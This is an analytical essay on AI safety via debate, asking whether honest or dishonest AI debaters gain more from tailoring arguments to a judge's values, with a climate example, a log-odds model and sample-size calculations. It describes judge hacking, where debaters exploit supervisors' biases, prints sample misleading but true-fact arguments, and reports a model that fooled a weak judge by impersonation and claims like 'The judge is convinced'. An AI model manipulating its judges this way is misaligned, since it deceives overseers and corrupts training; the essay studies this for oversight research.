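# Tailoring arguments to a judge's values and identity in adversarial persuasion

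## What it means to tailor an argument to a judge

Tailoring an argument means choosing its content or wording to fit what the speaker knows about the person who will judge it. The practice is as old as rhetoric. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019), a review of modern experiments, quotes Blaise Pascal's advice to learn which principles a person accepts and then look for what the case has in common with them. Trial lawyers do this with juries, and candidates do it with voters. In adversarial persuasion, two speakers defend opposing answers before the same judge, so both can tailor. If the question has a correct answer, one of them is using knowledge of the judge to defend a false answer.

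Suppose a judge named Carl must decide whether human activity has caused most of the warming of the Earth's surface since 1950. The true answer is yes. Carl is a retired Army mechanic in Wyoming who votes Republican, resents federal rules about what he may drive, and has always thought of climate change as the other party's cause. He has no training in the science and would prefer the answer to be no. This is a clash case, meaning a question whose true answer conflicts with the judge's values, identity or prior beliefs.

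### Debate and consultancy

Carl's verdict matters more than usual if the two speakers are AI systems and the verdict helps to train them. Developers train language models partly by rewarding outputs that people or other models judge to be good, and this works less well as the outputs become too difficult for the judge to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between AI systems as a way around this problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) restates the idea for systems that exceed human ability: people may be unable to find the flaws in such a system's work, but a second system of equal strength may find them and point them out.

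In the game, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, who knows less than either system, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each system is trained to maximize its chance of winning. In the version that Irving and his co-authors first described, neither system has to lie, because both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign the sides, however, so that they know which one is right. The honest debater is then the system assigned the true answer, and the dishonest debater is the one assigned the false one, regardless of what either "believes".

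Irving and colleagues use a question about where to go on holiday to explain why a short exchange can be enough. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, and the judge likes the sound of Bali. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply raises something the judge had not considered, and the exchange follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, the line they follow is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go masters is better from one game between them.

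In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and its votes determined the rewards. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The reward is the same whether a vote is won by proof or by flattery. This can lead to "judge hacking", which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe as AI systems learning to exploit the biases and prior beliefs of whoever supervises them. Buhl and colleagues accordingly list good human input among the assumptions of their case for debate, and they confine that case to technical research questions, which are far from Carl's question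 and on which they expect people to have less systematic bias.

The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a photograph that two debaters can see and the judge cannot. One debater says truthfully that it shows a cat, and points to a small green patch as the eye. The other, who has to argue that it shows a dog, calls the patch a blade of grass. The first debater can then point out that grass would also show green above or below the patch. The liar has to keep inventing claims that fit the rest of the photograph, and the honest debater only has to find one that doesn't. Irving and colleagues call the premise an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

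Experimenters compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In the consultancy setup of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a single expert argues for one of two answers, with an even chance that it is the right one, and the judge questions the expert and then decides. Carl would hear from one adviser, who half the time would tell him that the warming is natural, and nobody would contradict it. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound right to a rater who cannot tell whether it is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that the comparison can overstate debate's advantage, because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would never have given makes consultancy look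 worse than it is. They prefer "open" consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer.

### What a debater can know about a judge

A debater might know Carl's moral values, his group identity and his prior belief. His moral values are what he counts as right and wrong in general, such as his view that people owe something to their country and to the land their parents left them. His group identity is the people he regards as his own, namely veterans, Republicans and people from Wyoming. His prior belief is the probability he gives an answer before anyone has argued with him, say 35 percent that humans caused most of the warming. Someone can share one of these with Carl and not the others, though they are easy to confuse because in him they all point the same way. A Democrat on the next ranch may feel exactly as he does about inherited land, and a Republican meteorologist may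 share his party and be quite sure of the true answer.

Debate experiments have separated knowledge of a judge's reactions from knowledge of the judge's identity to varying degrees, sometimes by accident. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, debaters could see the probability the judge gave each answer at every turn, but participants did not learn one another's identities until the session was over. A debater could therefore tell that an argument had failed without knowing who the judge was. The questions were about obscure science fiction stories, so the judge's politics had little bearing on them, and in 91 percent of debates the judge began between 45 and 55 percent.

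Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges by their general outlook on COVID-19, half of them close to the scientific consensus and half sceptical of it. When the judges first answered each specific claim, before the debates, the sceptics were right 62.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for the others. A debater who knew only a judge's outlook could therefore have inferred almost nothing about whether that judge's first answer was right.

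A study can make the link tighter by design. Carro and colleagues wrote their claims so that a false general belief would make a false specific one more attractive. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will more readily accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. They recorded these beliefs but didn't show them to the debaters, who could tailor their arguments only by guessing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) instead gave the debating models a judge persona, that is, a description of the judge. The models tended to prefer the side that suited the persona over the side that suited their own prior beliefs.

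Values are the hardest of the three to write down, and most work on tailoring arguments to them uses the terms of moral foundations theory. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) defines the five kinds of moral concern that the theory began with. Care is about protecting others from suffering, and fairness is about justice and equitable treatment. Loyalty is allegiance to one's group, authority is respect for hierarchy and rules, and purity is the wish to keep what is sacred or clean from contamination. The first two protect individuals, and the other three hold groups together. American liberals put care and fairness well ahead of the rest, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, reports that liberals score only slightly higher than conservatives on care and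 fairness, and that the larger gaps are on loyalty, authority and purity. The paper also uses data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality, meaning equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, meaning that people get what they have earned.

This is a useful but rough guide for a debater facing Carl. An appeal to loyalty or purity is a reasonable bet, and he may well understand "fair" differently than a liberal judge does. His politics don't show that he doesn't care about suffering. All of this infers Carl's values from his group, so it could be wrong about him.

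### Four arguments for one judge

A debater who knows some of this can change the argument in several ways. The simplest is to choose and lead with evidence that this judge will find credible or congenial. Another is to invoke a different value. In moral reframing, the best-studied form of this, the debater argues for a position that the audience tends to oppose by appealing to moral values that the audience holds. Feinberg and Willer give the example of a case for same-sex marriage that describes gay Americans as proud and patriotic instead of making the usual appeal to equal rights. In the environmental studies they review, one message emphasized the dirtiness and impurity of a polluted environment, and another presented environmentalism as part of the "American way of life". Such appeals often moved conservatives more than the standard ones did. The debater can also change which group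 appears to agree. Identity-congruent framing presents the conclusion as one that members of the judge's own group would accept or be proud of.

Here is how the two debaters might address Carl, first without any thought of who he is and then with him in mind.

| | Plain | Tailored to Carl |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater:** people caused most of the warming | The extra carbon dioxide in the air carries the isotopic signature of coal, oil and gas. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface warmed, which added greenhouse gas would cause and a stronger sun would not. | Air Force scientists studied how carbon dioxide absorbs heat because heat-seeking missiles depended on it, and the same physics ties the warming to the fuel we burn. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, accepted as much, and anyone who loves this country wants to hand it on clean. |
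| **Dishonest debater:** nature caused most of the warming | The Earth warmed and cooled many times before there were people. Water vapour, not carbon dioxide, accounts for the largest share of the natural greenhouse effect. | The record highs of Kansas and North Dakota date from 1936, and families who ranched through that summer handed the land on to their grandchildren. Most conservative Republicans doubt that people are the main cause of today's warming, and many who assert it want Washington to write the rules for your truck. |

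Both tailored arguments change all three things at once. The honest debater replaces isotopes with the Air Force, appeals to loyalty and purity, and cites a Republican whom Carl may respect. The dishonest debater cites a hot summer that came before most of the emissions, appeals to tradition, and tells Carl where his side stands.

The dishonest debater's answer is false, but every statement offered in support of it is true. The 1936 records are real, but extremes in two states cannot show what has driven the average temperature of the whole planet since 1950. The statement about what most conservative Republicans think is also accurate, but it is only evidence of their opinions. An honest opponent has no false statement to refute and has to explain instead why the true ones do not support the conclusion. That is a different task from correcting a debater who has called a cat's eye a blade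 of grass, and it uses up some of the 100 words a turn that Carro and colleagues allowed their debaters.

A rule against inventing facts gives little protection against selective emphasis. In the detective-story debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), both debaters draw on the same story and may not invent facts, but their opening speeches stress different facts. Such selection does harm when nobody answers it. Michael and colleagues attributed 52 percent of the wrong verdicts in their human consultancies to experts who had obscured the relevant evidence.

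In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs, one honest and one lying, argue over which handwritten digit an image showed. The programs took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. Both planned their moves by testing them on the judge itself, which amounts to tailoring with perfect knowledge of the judge. With six pixels, and with the lying program required to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9 percent of the time, whereas the judge was right on 59.4 percent of images when the pixels were chosen at random. This result is encouraging but limited, because the judge was a small image classifier that had blind spots but no political affiliation.

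Carl's party affiliation puts the two debaters in different positions. Only the honest debater can do moral reframing in the strict sense, because only the honest debater is arguing for something that Carl tends to oppose. None of Carl's values bears on what warmed the planet, so reframing can only make the true answer easier to accept. The tailored version also leaves out the cooling of the upper atmosphere, which was the best evidence in the plain one. The dishonest debater gives up less, having had no good evidence to begin with, and is telling Carl what he would like to hear. Irving and colleagues worried about such a judge from the start. They asked whether any reply could dislodge a debater's opening falsehood if the judge already believed it. They expected skilled debaters to work on the judge's bias in either direction, and thought that this would help if the bias is easier to reduce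 than to amplify, and hurt if it is not. Both debaters therefore have some use for knowing who Carl is, which leaves the question of which one gains more from it.

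## Three views of who gains from tailoring

Some people expect the dishonest debater to gain more from knowing the judge. Others expect the honest debater to gain as much or more. A third group thinks tailoring helps neither debater much, because facts and sound arguments decide most verdicts. Few writers hold only one of these views, and Irving, one of the inventors of debate, has given arguments for two of them.

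Everyone can agree that Carl is a hard judge for the honest debater. The three views differ on what changes once both debaters learn who he is. A side's tailoring gain is how much its chance of winning rises when it tailors, with all else held fixed. A debater who is very likely to lose can still have the larger gain. Several of the arguments below are weaker than they look because they confuse a debater's chance of winning with its tailoring gain.

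### The false side gains more

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. Judges who drop a bias when somebody points it out reward debaters for doing so, and the debates end up less biased than the judges were. Other judges like having their bias confirmed and reward debaters for confirming it. The best debating agent then "might be quite malicious", they wrote, and win with convincing but wrong arguments. They suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability. They said this was just an intuition, and that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

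Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have since described the worry as one of systematic error. They expect a judge's random mistakes to cancel out in training, since a judge who rewards a lie today may punish the same lie tomorrow, but mistakes that always go in the same direction don't cancel out. If Carl reliably sides with whoever invokes his party, a debater trained on his verdicts will learn to invoke it. More argument wouldn't solve the problem either. Buhl and colleagues want a short debate to give the same answer as working through the whole tree of arguments, but even the whole tree gives a wrong answer if the judge errs in the same direction on enough of its branches.

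The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists "idiosyncratic priors" and "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error, alongside limited attention and flaws in reasoning. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) treats biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision. The distinction fits Carl, whose loyalty to his party is not a mistake in the way that misreading a graph is, though a debater can exploit both. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

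Nothing so far favours falsehood as such. A judge who leans towards his party helps whichever debater the party agrees with. If Carl is asked whether American murderers use handguns far more often than rifles, the true answer is yes, which anyone who opposes a ban on rifles will welcome. But debate matters most where a judge would go wrong without help, and Carl is likely to go wrong where the truth is unwelcome. People who expect the false side to gain more offer four reasons why tailoring would make things worse in those cases.

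One view is that tailoring favors the liar, because there is a single true answer and many false ones, so a liar can choose the falsehood that suits the judge. The digit experiment of Irving and colleagues contains a small example. The lies that worked were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, because the judge was easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. When the lying program had to name its digit in advance, the experimenters credited it with a win if any of the nine possible lies would have worked, and the honest program won 88.9 percent of the time. When the lying program could change its lie midway and win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest program's share of wins fell to 74.4 percent.

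Most debate experiments take both freedoms away, because the experimenter writes the two answers in advance. The dishonest debater facing Carl has to argue that nature caused most of the warming, and can't switch to claiming that there has been no warming, even if Carl would like that better. The debater can still choose a supporting story, blaming the sun, ocean cycles or volcanoes, depending on which Carl prefers. The honest debater can also choose among the many facts that support the true answer. But a false story has to fit only the facts that come up in the debate, and the honest debater has just a few turns to bring up facts that don't fit. The dishonest debater therefore still has more freedom, but the difference is much smaller than talk of one truth and many lies suggests.

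A more serious argument concerns how closely the judge examines each side. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed that people assess evidence in ways that protect their standing in the groups they belong to. Kahan has since argued that this can be sensible for the individual. Carl's beliefs about carbon dioxide won't alter the climate, but he could lose friends by saying the wrong thing about it at the veterans' hall. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich, in *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991), described the resulting double standard. When people want a claim to be true, they ask whether they can believe it, so one respectable reason is enough. When they don't, they ask whether they must believe it, so one unresolved point is enough to reject it.

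With Carl as the judge, then, the dishonest debater needs to give only one respectable reason, while the honest debater has to settle every unresolved point. Irving and colleagues noticed that the format adds another difficulty, because debaters argue about the points on which they disagree. If both accept the temperature records but Carl privately doubts them, neither debater has a reason to defend the records, and the honest debater's case rests on a premise that Carl doesn't accept.

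All of this explains why the honest debater starts behind, but it gives much less reason to think that tailoring widens the gap. If one respectable reason is enough for Carl, the dishonest debater has probably supplied it with the plain remark that the Earth warmed and cooled many times before there were people, and tailoring that remark would add little. The honest debater could gain a lot from an argument that made the true answer feel less like desertion. Kahan's theory predicts a larger gain for the false side only if we add that tailoring can make a judge more defensive. The line about Washington writing the rules for Carl's truck might do that. It is no evidence that nature warmed the planet, but it reminds Carl what he would be conceding if he agreed with the other debater, so he may hold the isotope evidence to a higher standard. This is plausible and can be tested, because the remark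 should then lower his opinion of the opponent's evidence as well as raise his opinion of the speaker.

The audience for the verdict also matters. Kahan's account depends on a person's standing with other people, and a judge who clicks a button anonymously on a research website has few people to answer to. Irving and colleagues cite a study by Kahan suggesting that people can score better on science tests when told to answer with what is known rather than what they believe. Carl may already know what climate scientists think. If so, part of his resistance depends on how the experimenter words the question.

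Value appeals might also favour the false side because they displace evidence, and the false side has less evidence to lose. In an invented example, the honest debater's evidence deserves 8 points and the dishonest debater's deserves 2, but Carl gives each half the credit it deserves, so they score 4 and 1. If each debater then replaces half of its evidence with a tailored appeal worth 2 points, the honest debater loses 2 points of evidence and stays at 4, while the dishonest debater loses only half a point and rises to 2.5.

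The result is quite different if the appeal gets Carl to listen. Suppose it takes up hardly any room and raises the credit he gives the speaker's evidence from a half to three quarters. The honest debater's score then rises from 4 to 6, and the dishonest debater's from 1 to 1.5. The argument therefore depends on whether an appeal to values replaces evidence in the judge's mind or gets the judge to consider it, though it could easily do some of both.

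On some questions, the judge's values are also evidence. In Irving and Askell's version of the holiday debate, one debater complains that Bali is too hot and the other replies, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The reply is tailored to one judge, but it is also an excellent argument, because where that judge should go depends on what the judge likes. The worry that value appeals crowd out evidence applies to questions like Carl's, where his values have no bearing on the answer.

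The last reason is that an honest debater may be unable to profess values it doesn't hold, while a liar will profess anything. Some people object to moral reframing because of similar concerns about integrity. As an argument about debate, this is the weakest of the four. An honest debater need not even believe its assigned answer, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out, and rewarding debaters for winning gives neither side a reason to have scruples. Current models already have some, but these may well hinder the liar more. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to keep to a consistent general position, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreeing with each other. Tailoring also rarely requires a debater to profess values it doesn't hold. A debater can tell Carl that people who love their country have reason to want it clean without claiming to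 be one of them.

### The honest side gains as much, or more

The honest debater can learn whatever the dishonest debater learns about Carl. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of persuasive technique doesn't depend on whether the argument is true. In their experiment, rhetorical tactics such as padding and jargon were used sometimes by the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes by the side accusing an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. If tailoring works the same way, two debaters who both tailor their arguments should leave the judge's view roughly unchanged.

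However, Liu and colleagues gave the tactics to only one side in each debate, so they did not test what happens when both sides use them. Tailoring could also do harm even if neither side gains more from it than the other. Suppose each debater gives up half of its evidence to make room for appeals to Carl's loyalties. Neither gains an advantage, but Carl hears half as much evidence about the climate. He is then more likely to fall back on what he already thought, which is false in a clash case.

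A stronger version of this view holds that the honest side gains more, because the side facing an unsympathetic judge has more room to improve. Carl gives the true answer a 35 percent probability. If that is also his chance of deciding for it, the honest debater has 65 points left to win and the dishonest debater has 35. But these figures overstate the honest side's advantage. Suppose a good tailored argument doubles the odds of the side that uses it. The honest debater could then raise Carl's chance of choosing the true answer from 35 percent to 52, a gain of 17 points, while the dishonest debater could lower it to 21, a gain of 14. For a judge who starts at 10 percent, the gains are 8 points and 5. The honest side gains only about 3 points more in each case, and only if the two arguments are equally strong, which people who expect the false side to gain more deny.

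They can also answer the point about moral reframing, though less easily. Reframing helps a debater defend a position the judge doesn't welcome, and with Carl as judge, only the honest debater has such a position. Kahan, whose theory supports the best argument for the false side's advantage, has himself recommended something close to reframing, which is to present evidence in forms that affirm people's values and don't threaten them. In a clash case, this would help the honest side. But it may not carry over to matters of fact. Much of the research on reframing measures support for policies and candidates, and a value can be a good reason to support a policy. Carl may come to want cleaner air because he loves Wyoming and still think that the sun warmed the planet.

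Irving and Askell describe an informal debate that the honest debater lost because they knew too little about the judge. Two experts, one of whom was lying, debated a question in theoretical computer science. The layperson who sat in on the debate believed the liar, as did the other lay judges who read the transcript, because they misunderstood what the question meant. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake, though it was easy to correct. In a later debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest expert.

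These were two debates on different questions among colleagues and acquaintances, so they prove very little. They do illustrate that an honest speaker needs to know what the listener has misunderstood, which talk of manipulation tends to obscure. The expert didn't know what the judge believed about the question, and knowing that the judge was a Republican mechanic wouldn't have helped. The honest side may benefit most from using information about a judge to find the false premise that keeps the judge from accepting its argument, and a list of the judge's values and affiliations is a poor guide to that.

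The remaining argument for this view is that an opponent can expose pandering. Irving and Askell say a debater can point out the judge's biases. They apply this to an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up résumés and found that employers' rate of reply depended on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Irving and Askell suggest that if a debater had to argue against a candidate because of the name, at least some judges might find the argument obviously racist and be put off discriminating. Stating a bias openly may stop judges from acting on it as they would in a snap decision. Irving and colleagues would also instruct judges to punish a debater if the opponent shows that the debater misled them.

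Liu and colleagues offer some support. Participants who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical tactic chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But only 30 percent identified it, and they were asked after the verdict, so the difference doesn't show that a warning from an opponent would have had the same effect.

Carl's case would also be harder than a case of jargon. A judge can admit to being fooled by long words without giving up anything important. But if the honest debater tells Carl that the appeal to his party was a trick, Carl may think the debater is saying his party is the problem. Irving and colleagues mention a related difficulty with their version of debate, in which exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's points should be enough to win. A judge who has seen one weak point refuted may still believe another that is emotionally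 convincing. The dishonest debater can also make the accusation of tailoring, by truthfully telling Carl that the honest debater brought up the Air Force only because Carl was in the Army.

### Facts and good arguments decide

Tailoring can help only if different judges respond to different arguments. The political scientist Alexander Coppock, in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), argued that on the whole they don't. When he gave people with opposed politics the same information, they generally moved in the same direction and by similar amounts. They still disagreed afterwards because they had started far apart. If he is right, the isotope evidence should move Carl about as far as it would move a Democrat. The argument that works best on other judges would also work best on Carl, so a debater who had found it would gain nothing from knowing how he votes.

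On this view, a debater mainly offers information. Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate but gave most of their model judges no comparable benefit. They suggest that debate may help most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds. Liu and colleagues asked their participants to explain their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on other things, such as motive. This fits the idea that judges do best when they attend to the facts of the case, though it may only mean that detective stories tend to depend on physical evidence.

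The view is even more convincing when a question has little to do with the judge's values or identity. Most algebra problems have no connection to party politics, and an appeal to loyalty is of little use to a judge checking a proof. Even so, Buhl and colleagues expect judges of technical work to have cognitive biases and lapses in reasoning. A debater could exploit those too, but would have less need to know the judge's politics.

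Tailoring can matter even when judges are persuaded mainly by facts, because a debater can choose facts to suit the judge, as the dishonest debater did with the record highs of 1936. An experiment that varies only the moral language around a fixed set of facts would not detect this. The truth may also lose, because if judges respond to information they cannot check, a liar with plenty of claims to offer can do well without knowing anything about the judges.

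"Argument quality" also depends more on the judge than this view implies. Deans-Browne and Singmann, whom Carro and colleagues cite, reported in 2026 that people's prior beliefs affect how good an everyday argument seems to them more than its actual quality does. Carl may therefore think an argument is good because it fits what he already believes. This is compatible with Coppock's results, since Carl could rate the isotope argument poorly and still move slightly toward its conclusion. But a judge has to pick a winner, and the rating may affect that decision more than the shift in belief does.

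Tailoring that has too small an effect to interest a political campaign could still shape what a model learns to do. If a tailored sentence raised a debater's chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent, the difference would hardly matter to someone reading a single debate. But a training run may contain many thousands of debates, and it rewards whatever wins slightly more often.

### The questions that divide them

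The three views make different predictions about five things, and evidence about one of them doesn't settle the others.

1. **Does framing an argument in a judge's own values persuade better than a plain argument?** If it doesn't, the dispute about which side benefits is largely over, at least as far as values are concerned. If it does, it matters whether the framing changes beliefs about facts or only support for policies.

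2. **Do language models profit from knowing who the reader is?** People might respond to well-chosen appeals that models are bad at choosing. A model might also be so persuasive without any information about the reader that the information adds nothing.

3. **Does an opponent's reply cancel the advantage?** Those who expect the gains to cancel need either counter-tailoring or exposure to work. Kahan's theory gives a reason to doubt that exposure works when the appeal is to the judge's identity.

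4. **Does the false side gain more when the truth is unwelcome?** This is the only one of the five that compares the two sides directly. An experiment would have to give the same judge's details to the honest debater in some debates and to the dishonest debater in others. Liu and colleagues varied the side in this way, but used the same tactics on every judge.

5. **Will training teach debaters to tailor when nobody has told them to?** Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use each tactic. Irving and Askell warned that an experiment with unpractised debaters might show honesty winning only because the liars had not yet learned to lie well. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve problems for a weakened judge with no critic to answer it, the model took to impersonation and to comments such as "The judge is convinced". They found that adding an opponent made it harder to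 fool the judge, but their problems were mathematical, and the judge was a model with no party to be loyal to.

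## How to measure which side gains more

We can separate the judge's starting point from each debater's gain from tailoring by writing the verdict as a sum of these three terms. The natural unit is log-odds. If p is the probability that the judge picks the true answer, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero when the judge is equally likely to pick either answer, positive when the judge leans towards the true one, and negative when the judge leans towards the false one.

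### A formula for the verdict

Log-odds that the judge picks the truth = E + kC + gT·xT − gF·xF

- E is the weight of evidence, meaning the log-odds after a plain debate before a judge who has no stake in the answer.
- C is +1 if the truth suits the judge and −1 in a clash case.
- k is the pull of the judge's identity.
- xT is 1 if the honest debater tailors and 0 if not, and xF is the same for the dishonest debater.
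- gT and gF are the two gains, or how far each side's tailoring moves the log-odds in its own favour.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give a reason for adding the terms together, which is that under Bayes' rule each independent piece of evidence shifts a judge's log-odds by a fixed amount. In their version of debate, the judge therefore ends up at the prior log-odds, plus the strongest evidence one debater can present in the turns available, minus the strongest evidence the other can. They suggest representing a judge's bias as a wrong prior, as kC does here. Economists have reached similar formulas for lobbying and other contests. In *Persuasion as a contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) derive a formula for the chance of persuading an audience, based on the truth, the audience's biases and the resources each party spends. *Inside the West Wing*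 (2022) derives the same kind of curve by assuming that the decision-maker sees the evidence through random noise.

As an illustration, suppose E is 0.8 and k is 0.5. No experiment has estimated these values. A neutral judge then picks the truth 69 percent of the time. In a clash case, identity alone would put the judge at 38 percent, close to Carl's starting 35 percent. A plain debate brings the log-odds to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, or 57 percent. For a judge whose identity favors the truth, the same debate brings them to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, or 79 percent.

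If only the dishonest debater tailors, with gF = 0.4, the log-odds in the clash case fall to −0.1 and accuracy falls to 48 percent. That gain is close to the shift of 0.37 that Liu and colleagues estimated for their rhetorical tactics. If the honest debater also tailors and gains just as much, accuracy returns to 57 percent. If the dishonest debater gains 0.6 and the honest debater only 0.3, the log-odds are zero and accuracy is 50 percent.

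The three views of who gains from tailoring are about gF and gT, not k, even though Carl's loyalties leave the honest debater 21 points worse off here than with a judge who welcomes the truth.

The log-odds also measure how much a debater gains by arguing for the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes scoring any method of supervision by its "agent score difference". This is the logarithm of the probability that a judge gives the true answer when an AI system argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for that instead. If two equally able debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript in both cases, so the score is the log-odds of the truth. With no debate, it is the judge's prior log-odds. For Carl that is −0.62, so a system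 rewarded for agreeing with him would do better by defending the falsehood. The plain debate raises the score to 0.3, which rewards honesty, but tailoring that gains 0.6 for the false side and 0.3 for the true side removes that reward.

The formula simplifies a lot. Each g has to be a net gain, because a debater has to leave out some evidence to make room for an appeal to Carl's loyalties. An appeal that gets Carl to listen would multiply the effect of the honest debater's evidence, and a sum can represent that only roughly. Kovařík and Carey's judge also takes each piece of evidence at face value and ignores that a debater selected it. An experimenter can compare the two gains without assuming that the formula is right.

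### Accuracy with both sides tailoring and with neither

Suppose an experimenter assigns each debate at random to one of four conditions, according to which debaters tailor. With gains of 0.6 for the dishonest debater and 0.3 for the honest one, a judge in a clash case would pick the truth this often:

| | Dishonest debater argues plainly | Dishonest debater tailors |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater argues plainly** | 57.4% | 42.6% |
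| **Honest debater tailors** | 64.6% | 50.0% |

The dishonest debater gains 14.8 points by tailoring against an opponent who doesn't tailor and 14.6 against one who does, an average of 14.7. The honest debater gains 7.2 and 7.4 points, an average of 7.3. The dishonest debater's excess gain is the difference between these averages, 7.4 points. This equals the drop in accuracy from 57.4 when neither side tailors to 50.0 when both do.

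The match is no accident. Write P00 for accuracy when neither side tailors, P10 when only the honest side does, P01 when only the dishonest side does, and P11 when both do. Then:

False side's average gain = ½[(P00 − P01) + (P10 − P11)]

Honest side's average gain = ½[(P10 − P00) + (P11 − P01)]

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels both one-sided conditions and leaves P00 − P11. This is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the log-odds formula being correct.

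This definition also settles two points from the dispute over who gains. First, neither side has more room to improve on average. When tailoring doubles the odds, the honest debater gains 17 points and the dishonest debater 14 if the opponent argues plainly, but those figures swap if the opponent tailors. Second, tailoring can't make verdicts worse without favouring either side. Both debaters may drop evidence to make room for tailoring, but evidence mostly helps the honest debater, so if accuracy falls when both tailor, the dishonest side has gained more.

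An experimenter who only wants to know which side gains more can therefore skip the conditions in which only one side tailors, and compare debates in which both sides tailor with debates in which neither does. Rahman and colleagues have come closest to this by comparing model debaters with and without access to the judge's persona.

The one-sided conditions are still worth running if the difference is near zero, because that result could mean either that neither side gained or that both gained a lot by similar amounts. It could also mean that the judge ignores the arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of model judges in legal disputes, warns that a judge that picks at random or always prefers the first speaker can look impossible to persuade, so it is worth checking that the judge at least responds to better evidence.

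Percentages can also mislead when the experimenter compares clash cases with others. If the gains stay at 0.6 and 0.3 but the truth suits the judge, accuracy falls from 78.6 to 73.1 percent when both sides tailor, an excess gain of 5.5 points instead of 7.4. Neither debater's skill at tailoring has changed, but the same shift in log-odds moves a percentage less when it starts further from 50. Anyone who claims that the false side gains more *because* the truth is unwelcome should show that the difference also appears in log-odds.

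### How many verdicts it takes

Each verdict is either right or wrong, so small differences are hard to see. By the usual standard, an experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (the test's power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For accuracy near 50 percent, the number of verdicts needed in each of two arms is about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

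where d is the difference to detect, 0.25 is the variance of a fifty-fifty verdict, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 and 80 percent. For a difference of 5 points this gives about 1,570 verdicts in each arm. For 2 points, which could still matter to a debater in training, it gives about 9,800.

Testing whether the excess gain is larger in clash cases is harder, because it means estimating a difference between two differences. The experimenter needs four cells: clash cases with and without tailoring, and other cases with and without it. Detecting a 5-point difference in excess gain takes about 3,140 verdicts per cell, or 12,560 in total. At 11 minutes a debate, the average in the study by Rahman and colleagues, that is about 2,300 hours of judging. In a similar comparison from that study, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and by 4.7 points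 among sceptics, but the test for a difference between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13), even with 448 sessions of each protocol.

The excess gain is harder to measure without the condition in which both sides tailor. The experimenter then has to estimate it as twice the plain accuracy minus the sum of the accuracies in the two one-sided conditions. Any error in the plain condition counts double, so detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 4,700 verdicts per condition. The result also applies only to opponents who argue plainly. Liu and colleagues, who were asking a different question, had 72 verdicts on plain debates and 297 on debates in which one side used a tactic.

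These figures assume independent verdicts, but verdicts from the same person are not independent. Rahman and colleagues obtained their 448 debate sessions from 51 judges, or almost nine each. If an experimenter assigned each judge to a single arm, and verdicts by the same judge had a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,570 would grow to about 2,180. It is better to let every judge see some debates of each kind, on different questions.

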